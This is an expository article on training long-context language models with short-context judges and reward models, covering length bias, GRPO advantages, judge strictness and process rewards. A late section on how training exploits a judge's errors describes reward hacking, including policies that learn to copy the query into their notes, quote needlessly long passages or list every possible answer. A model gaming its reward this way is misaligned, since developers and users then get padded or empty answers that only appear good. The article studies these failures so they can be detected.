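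A judge that sees only the summaries can't tell whether an explanation is missing from the novel or the summariser left it out. The summariser may also hide a real fault. If the daughter drowns and later lights the lamp, the summariser might write that she "returned", which would hide the contradiction.

*What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (Yang and Jin, 2025) compared three ways of evaluating novels, using 600 recent novels averaging 121,000 tokens and their Goodreads reader ratings. The first method averaged the scores of individual chapters, with a summary of the earlier plot as context. The second updated a running evaluation chapter by chapter, in order. The third evaluated a plot summary, a character analysis and excerpts that showed the writing style.

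Averaging chapter scores and judging a summary both agreed with readers better than the running evaluation did. Averaging was better at assessing details, while judging a summary was much more efficient. But the readers' ratings are averages for whole books, from people with different tastes, so they give little indication of whether either method could choose the better of two drafts of the same story.

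### Length bias

In every subtask of Long-form RewardBench, the preferred responses are longer on average than the rejected ones. Preferred responses average 1,463 tokens and rejected ones 1,013 for open-ended questions, compared with 2,779 and 2,090 for writing. Huang and colleagues point out that a longer response often contains more useful information. But a judge that scored longer responses higher regardless of content would gain some accuracy on this benchmark, and a policy trained with that judge would learn to pad its answers.

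Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that length bias changes with response length. They trained an ordinary scalar reward model, then trained a small network to predict its scores from response length alone. The predicted score rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and sometimes fell slightly.

The usual remedy for length bias, subtracting a fixed amount per token, can go badly wrong on long responses. Suppose the bias adds one point over the first 100 tokens and then stops. A penalty of one point per 100 tokens would correct the scores of short responses, but it would put a 5,000-token report 10 points behind an equally good one of 4,000 tokens. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the longer report would win about once in 22,000 comparisons.

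Zhao and colleagues instead train the reward model on preference pairs while keeping its scores from correlating with the network's predictions. The original Qwen2.5-7B reward model was right on 80.7% of pairs when the preferred response was longer, but 56.9% when it was shorter. After the correction, these figures were 73.6% and 65.7%. Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.8%.

The plotted responses were mostly shorter than 300 tokens, so the curve may have a different shape for reports of several thousand tokens. A simple way to look for length bias in these longer responses too would be to report accuracy separately for pairs where the preferred response is the longer one and pairs where it is the shorter one.

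## Using short-context judges to train long-context models

Once a judge can score responses without the document, a developer can use its scores to train a policy that reads the document. The developer might have the judge score one batch of responses, for DPO or best-of-N selection, or score new responses throughout training.

### Three ways to use the scores

In the lease example, the policy receives the 100,000-token lease and the query, and writes several responses. The judge receives the query, the gold answer and one response at a time.

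For DPO, the developer pairs a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one, much as Sun and colleagues did for *SoLoPO*, then trains the policy on the pair with the lease in the prompt.

In best-of-N, the developer keeps the highest-scoring response and can fine-tune the policy on it. Using best-of-N to answer users' questions is harder because a new question has no gold answer, so a model would first have to read the lease and write a reference. But if that reference is good enough to judge by, the developer could just give it to the user. Selection is worthwhile only if some candidates are better than the reference, so the three-part input is more useful in training than after it.

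In online reinforcement learning, the policy writes new responses at every step and learns from their scores. Most of the recent long-context work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. The policy writes $G$ responses to the same prompt, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each response gets an *advantage*

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

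Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If two of eight responses pass a yes/no check, those two each get an advantage of 1.73 and the other six each get −0.58. If all eight pass or all fail, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

A judge error that raises every score in a group equally has no effect, as in the margin condition. Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the size of reward differences matter less. If the reference is too strong, two candidates might have win probabilities of 0.67% and 0.25%, which GRPO would turn into advantages of 1 and −1 in a group of two. This scaling helps if the small difference is real, but it magnifies noise just as much.

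### Training on short gold answers

In *Beyond Reward Engineering*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models with GRPO on 14,069 questions about inputs of up to 64,000 tokens. Most of the questions are synthetic, so their gold answers don't depend on a person or model reading the whole input correctly.

The questions cover three abilities:

- **Retrieval (3,000 questions).** A long passage might contain the sentence "Alice loves the texture of salmon", and the question asks who enjoys eating fish. The two share no keywords, so the model can't find the answer by matching words.
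- **Combining evidence (8,507).** One kind of question asks which of several basketball players was youngest when he won his first championship. The model has to work out each player's age from his birth year and the year of the win.
- **Reasoning (2,562).** A language model rewrites a hard mathematics problem as a story in at least five fragments, then the researchers scatter these through an unrelated document. The original problem supplies the answer.

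The researchers had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model try every question four times, and kept only the questions it got right at least once and wrong at least once. This makes it less common for every response in a group to get the same reward.

For most of the data, the reward is the share of words in the gold answer that also appear in the model's final answer. This doesn't work for the basketball question, because a model could get full marks by naming every player. It also treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers. For the mathematics problems and the questions comparing several entities, the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 therefore judges whether the answer matches the gold one.

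The table gives the change in score after training, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LongBench v1 (five question sets) | +5.7 | +5.9 | +10.8 |
| FRAMES | +5.0 | +2.9 | +6.4 |
| LongBench v2 | +7.0 | +2.5 | +4.8 |
| AA-LCR | +10.5 | +5.8 | +7.3 |
| DocFinQA | +8.6 | +0.8 | +10.5 |
| LongReason | +12.6 | +5.7 | +3.3 |
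| GraphWalks | +1.1 | −1.3 | +1.8 |
| **Average** | **+7.2** | **+3.2** | **+6.4** |

The results depend heavily on the choice of questions. Under the same training setup, the 1,591 questions from *QwenLong-L1* changed the three averages by +1.7, −0.9 and +2.2 points. That set is much smaller, but KeyChain-15K, which has about 15,000 questions of a single type, also produced smaller gains of 4.6, 2.2 and 2.8 points.

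The improvement extended beyond the training length. On LongBench v2, the 4-billion-parameter model gained 8.6 points on inputs of up to 64,000 tokens, 6.9 points between 64,000 and 256,000, and 2.1 points above 512,000. The researchers capped the input at 230,000 tokens, so the model didn't read the longest documents in full.

Xu and colleagues also took two techniques from QwenLong-L1.5, the successor to QwenLong-L1, to balance their eight datasets. Every batch contains a fixed share of each dataset, and advantages are scaled by how much rewards vary within each dataset. In a shorter training run, removing both techniques lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's average from 57.6 to 56.1.

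### Strict and lenient judges

A judge with a short gold answer still needs a rule for responses that contain more than that answer. *Beyond Reward Engineering* instructs the judge in its training prompt to accept any answer that matches in meaning and to consider only the conclusion. For example, if the gold answer is "Yes", "Yes, because..." is correct.

*InfoMem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models that take notes as they read, uses a much stricter judge prompt in its evaluation. The answer must have exactly the same meaning as the gold one, so that "nothing meaningful is missing and nothing meaningful is added", and the judge must reject it if unsure. In training, the paper replaces the judge with a string match that ignores minor formatting but not differences in wording.

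Suppose the query asks when the tenant may end the lease early, and the gold answer is "After month 18". The following verdicts come from applying each rule by hand.

| Final answer | Match in meaning | Nothing added | String match |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the eighteenth month | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| After month 18, with 60 days' notice (true) | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| After month 18, with no notice (false) | Probably pass | Fail | Fail |
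| After month 12 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

As with candidate C, neither judge can tell the true addition from the false one, because the gold answer doesn't mention notice.

With GRPO, the choice of judge affects what the policy learns to include. Suppose four of eight responses say "After month 18" and the other four add the correct notice period. With the strict judge, the short answers get an advantage of 1 and the fuller ones get −1, so the policy learns to leave out the notice period. With the lenient judge, all eight pass and the policy learns nothing. If the other four instead incorrectly added "with no notice", the policy would learn to leave that out with the strict judge, but would still learn nothing with the lenient one.

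Judges can also be strict about some things and lenient about others. Under the evaluation prompt for financial questions in *Beyond Reward Engineering*, the judge should accept 34.8% when the gold answer is 34.81%, but should accept a multi-part answer only if every part matches.

### Finding and using the right passage

A verdict on the final answer gives little information about how the policy reached it. The policy might find the termination clause and answer "month 18", or it might guess month 18 because that is a common term in leases. Both responses get full reward. If the policy finds the right clause but adds up the months incorrectly, it gets zero, the same as for a wrong answer that ignores the lease.

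Missing a single passage can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. *LazyMem* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that condenses old conversations for a language model, tested this on 40 questions. The answering model was right 77.5% of the time when it had all the necessary messages, but only 18.0% of the time when one of them was removed. Adding five messages not marked as necessary did no measurable harm.

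*LongR* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites *LongRLVR* (2026) for the claim that rewarding only the final answer brings limited gains on long inputs. To address this, *LongR* rewards the policy for quoting useful text from the document as it reasons.

A separate, frozen model, Qwen3-4B, measures how predictable each quotation is. Let $L(s)$ be its average loss per token on quotation $s$ with no other text, and $L(s \mid q,D)$ its loss when it has the query and the document. The reward for the quotation is

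$$1 - \frac{L(s \mid q, D)}{L(s)}.$$

If the loss falls from 4.0 to 0.4, the reward is 0.9. The policy receives the average of this reward over its quotations, plus its reward for a correct answer and the right format.

Even an irrelevant quotation can earn a positive reward, because a model can predict any text more easily when it can copy that text from the document. In one of the paper's examples, an irrelevant common-sense sentence gets 0.38 and the requested code gets 0.91. The method depends on relevant quotations scoring higher, as they did in all the paper's controlled comparisons.

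*LongR* loses part of the saving from a short-context judge because the frozen model has to process the document. But that model generates no text and can be small. An 8-billion-parameter policy scored 34.6% on LongBench v2 with a 1.7-billion-parameter frozen model, 36.2% with a 4-billion-parameter one and 36.8% with a 32-billion-parameter one.

### Crediting the correct steps in a wrong answer

*Incentivizing In-Depth Reasoning over Long Contexts with Process Advantage Shaping* (Peng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces LongPAS, a method for handling responses that are mostly right but reach the wrong answer. It checks answers with the same combination of rule and judge as *QwenLong-L1*.

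If the answer is wrong, LongPAS also checks each step of the reasoning, which requires a worked solution. The researchers build each question from a chain of 2 to 30 facts extracted from Wikipedia pages, so they already know the facts needed to answer it. They give the policy this chain along with the documents and have it write the solution.

A judge then decides whether each step of the failed response is valid by comparing it with the solution, and a second model measures how similar the two are in meaning. If the response's advantage is $A$, the advantage of step $j$ becomes

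$$A_j = A\,(1 - v_j c_j),$$

where $v_j$ is 1 for a valid step and 0 otherwise, and $c_j$ is the similarity. For a failed response with $A=-0.58$, a valid step with a similarity of 0.9 gets about −0.06, so the policy is hardly discouraged from repeating it. An invalid step keeps the full penalty. The steps of successful responses don't change.

Here the judge still doesn't read the document, but it has a better reference that includes the reasoning as well as the answer. The drawback is that ordinary questions about a lease or an annual report don't come with a known chain of facts. The judge may also give no credit for a valid step that isn't in the worked solution.

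Both checks seem to help. With the full method, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 72.3% on three sets of questions that require several facts. It scored 70.3% without the similarity measure and 68.3% without the judge's check, which is slightly below the 69.3% from plain GRPO.

### Rewarding useful notes

The policy in *InfoMem* reads the document 5,000 tokens at a time and keeps notes of up to 1,024 tokens, which the paper calls memory. It then answers using only the query and the notes. A correct answer gets the same reward whether the notes are focused or full of irrelevant material.

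Han and colleagues add a reward for notes that make the gold answer $y^*$ more likely. If $M$ is the final set of notes and $|y^*|$ is the number of tokens in the gold answer, this reward is

$$\frac{1}{|y^*|}\Big[\log P(y^* \mid q, M) - \log P(y^* \mid q)\Big].$$

For example, if the notes raise the probability of each token in the gold answer from 5% to 80%, the reward is $\log 16$, or about 2.8. The calculation uses only the query, the notes and the gold answer. The method applies the reward only to responses with the right answer, after rescaling it within each group. When the researchers also applied the reward to responses with wrong answers, training collapsed.

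This reward can distinguish supporting text from text that merely looks relevant. In a test on short passages, it was used to rank a genuine passage against two altered versions that no longer supported the answer. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.977, compared with 0.611 for a random order and 0.727 for the best method based on similarity of meaning. The task was made easier by including only questions that the scoring model could answer with the genuine passage but not without it.

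However, notes that state the right answer without evidence could also score highly. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the policy may learn to omit important qualifications. For example, it could omit the lease exception for a sale of the building.

### Comparison with rewarding only the answer

The next table compares each method with training on outcome rewards alone. All figures are percentages.

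| Method and model | Benchmark | Before RL | Outcome reward only | With the extra signal |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LongR, Qwen3-8B | LongBench v2 | 26.6 | 32.8 | 36.2 |
| LongR, Qwen3-4B | LongBench v2 | 25.7 | 30.4 | 35.4 |
| LongPAS, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | FRAMES | 46.8 | 60.9 | 64.9 |
| LongPAS, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | LongBench v2 | 37.3 | 42.1 | 42.9 |
| LongPAS, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | LongBench v2 | 48.3 | 44.5 | 54.3 |
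| InfoMem, Qwen2.5-1.5B | CorpusQA | 14.6 | 16.4 | 19.5 |
| InfoMem, Qwen2.5-1.5B | LongMemEval | 5.6 | 10.0 | 12.8 |

In most of the LongR and LongPAS results, rewarding only the answer produced at least about half of the total gain. The exception is the 30-billion-parameter model, whose score fell with this answer-only reward but rose with LongPAS.

The evidence for *LongR* is fairly good. Its prompt asks the policy to quote the document, which could itself improve the answers, so the researchers trained another 8-billion-parameter model with the same prompt but no reward for quotations. It scored 31.8%, 4.4 points below LongR. LongR's score stayed between 35.8% and 37.8% when the random seed used to generate its answers changed, though that doesn't show how much the score would vary between training runs.

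The *InfoMem* results are weaker. It beats the outcome reward by 10 questions out of 329 on CorpusQA and 14 out of 500 on LongMemEval, with each model evaluated once.

### Better rewards or better questions

Xu and colleagues argue that an outcome reward is enough if the training questions are varied and difficult. A comparison with Peng and colleagues' LongPAS paper gives this some support. Both teams trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking and tested it on LongBench v2, where it scored 40.6% in one paper and 40.5% in the other before training. With an outcome reward, it reached 47.6% after training on Xu and colleagues' questions but only 41.8% after training on Peng and colleagues'. Adding LongPAS raised the 41.8% to 42.3%, so changing the questions apparently made a much larger difference than changing the reward.

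The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, by contrast, scored about the same with both combinations, reaching 54.2% with Xu and colleagues' questions and an outcome reward, and 54.3% with Peng and colleagues' questions and LongPAS. A better reward may therefore make up for less suitable questions in some models. The two papers also used different numbers of questions (14,069 and 2,012), so the comparison can't separate the effect of the questions' variety from the effect of their number.

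Rewarding good reasoning doesn't always help. When Xu and colleagues added a reward from DeepSeek-V3.2 for reasoning that was coherent and used the retrieved information properly, the average score fell from 57.6 to 56.3. They suggest that the judge's scores were subjective because it had no record of which passages were relevant. A reward for reasoning probably needs a reference to check against, such as the worked solution given to the judge in LongPAS or the document given to the frozen model in LongR.

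### How training exploits a judge's errors

A judge's preference accuracy on a fixed set of responses doesn't determine how useful the judge will be in training, because the policy's responses change during training. Training makes whatever the judge overrates more common, including kinds of response that were too rare in the fixed set to affect the measured accuracy much.

Random errors are the less serious kind. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, whatever they look like. If a kind of response is correct with probability $p$, its expected reward is

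$$0.05 + 0.90p.$$

More accurate kinds of response still get higher rewards on average. The errors make learning slower but don't change what the policy learns to prefer.

Suppose the judge is almost perfect but accepts any response that lists all the possible answers. If the test set has five such responses in 1,000, this flaw lowers the judge's test accuracy by at most half a percentage point. But if each training step raises the odds of such a response by 10%, its share of the policy's output grows from 0.5% to 37% after 50 steps and about 99% after 100. By then the judge is wrong about nearly everything the policy writes, even though its test accuracy hasn't changed.

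How quickly this happens depends on how the developer uses the scores. Best-of-N doesn't change the policy, but a larger $N$ makes it more likely that at least one candidate is flawed. If 0.5% of responses are flawed, 7.7% of groups of 16 and 27% of groups of 64 contain at least one flawed response. DPO on a fixed set of pairs is limited to flaws that already appear in those pairs. Online reinforcement learning carries the greatest risk, because the policy keeps producing new responses and learning from the judge's mistakes.

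In some papers on long-context training, policies clearly exploited a reward. Han and colleagues rewarded notes for making the *query*, rather than the gold answer, more likely. The policy soon learned to copy the query into its notes, and it scored 26.2% on one question-answering test, compared with 36.8% for InfoMem. Yu, Chen and colleagues tested a variant of the *LongR* reward that used the absolute fall in loss instead of the relative one, and report that the policy tended to quote needlessly long or obscure passages. The 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 32.4% on LongBench v2, slightly below the one trained on outcomes alone.

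Those examples involve formulas, but a language model acting as a judge can have similar weaknesses, such as accepting answers with no real content. The policy may also learn one judge's particular preferences. If the same judge also evaluates the trained policy, the results will look better than they should.

Xu and colleagues' results provide a rough check on this, because DeepSeek-V3.2 was a training judge and also scored four of their seven benchmarks, while fixed rules scored the other three. The average gains for the three models were 7.4, 3.8 and 8.8 points on the judged benchmarks, compared with 6.9, 2.3 and 3.3 on the rule-scored ones. So some of the improvement is independent of the judge. The larger gains on the judged benchmarks could equally reflect the judge's biases or the difference in tasks.

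Giving the training judge a short piece of the source would let it catch some errors it would otherwise miss. In *LazyMem*, the judge compares each condensed message with the original and gives it 0 to 2 points for faithfulness and 0 to 2 for usefulness. A condensed message that scores 0 for faithfulness gets no quality reward, however useful it appears. The judge also has the query, the gold answer and the reasoning behind it, but doesn't have to read the whole conversation history. For the lease, this would mean giving the judge the clause that a response relies on, so that an invented notice period would lower the response's score.

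A developer can also look for drift by checking the judge again on responses from the trained policy. Han and colleagues did something similar for their evaluation judge, and a human annotator agreed with 96.8% of its verdicts on one trained model's answers to LongMemEval. High agreement was easy to reach, because the judge accepted only 10% of the answers, and rejecting all of them would have given about 90% agreement. The 16 disagreements are a lot compared with the 50 answers that the judge accepted.

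The annotator also worked from the gold answer without seeing the original conversations, so they had the same blind spots as the judge. A better check would be for people to read the source and assess samples of accepted responses from the beginning and end of training. If the share of false or incomplete answers is higher in the later sample, the policy is learning to exploit the judge.
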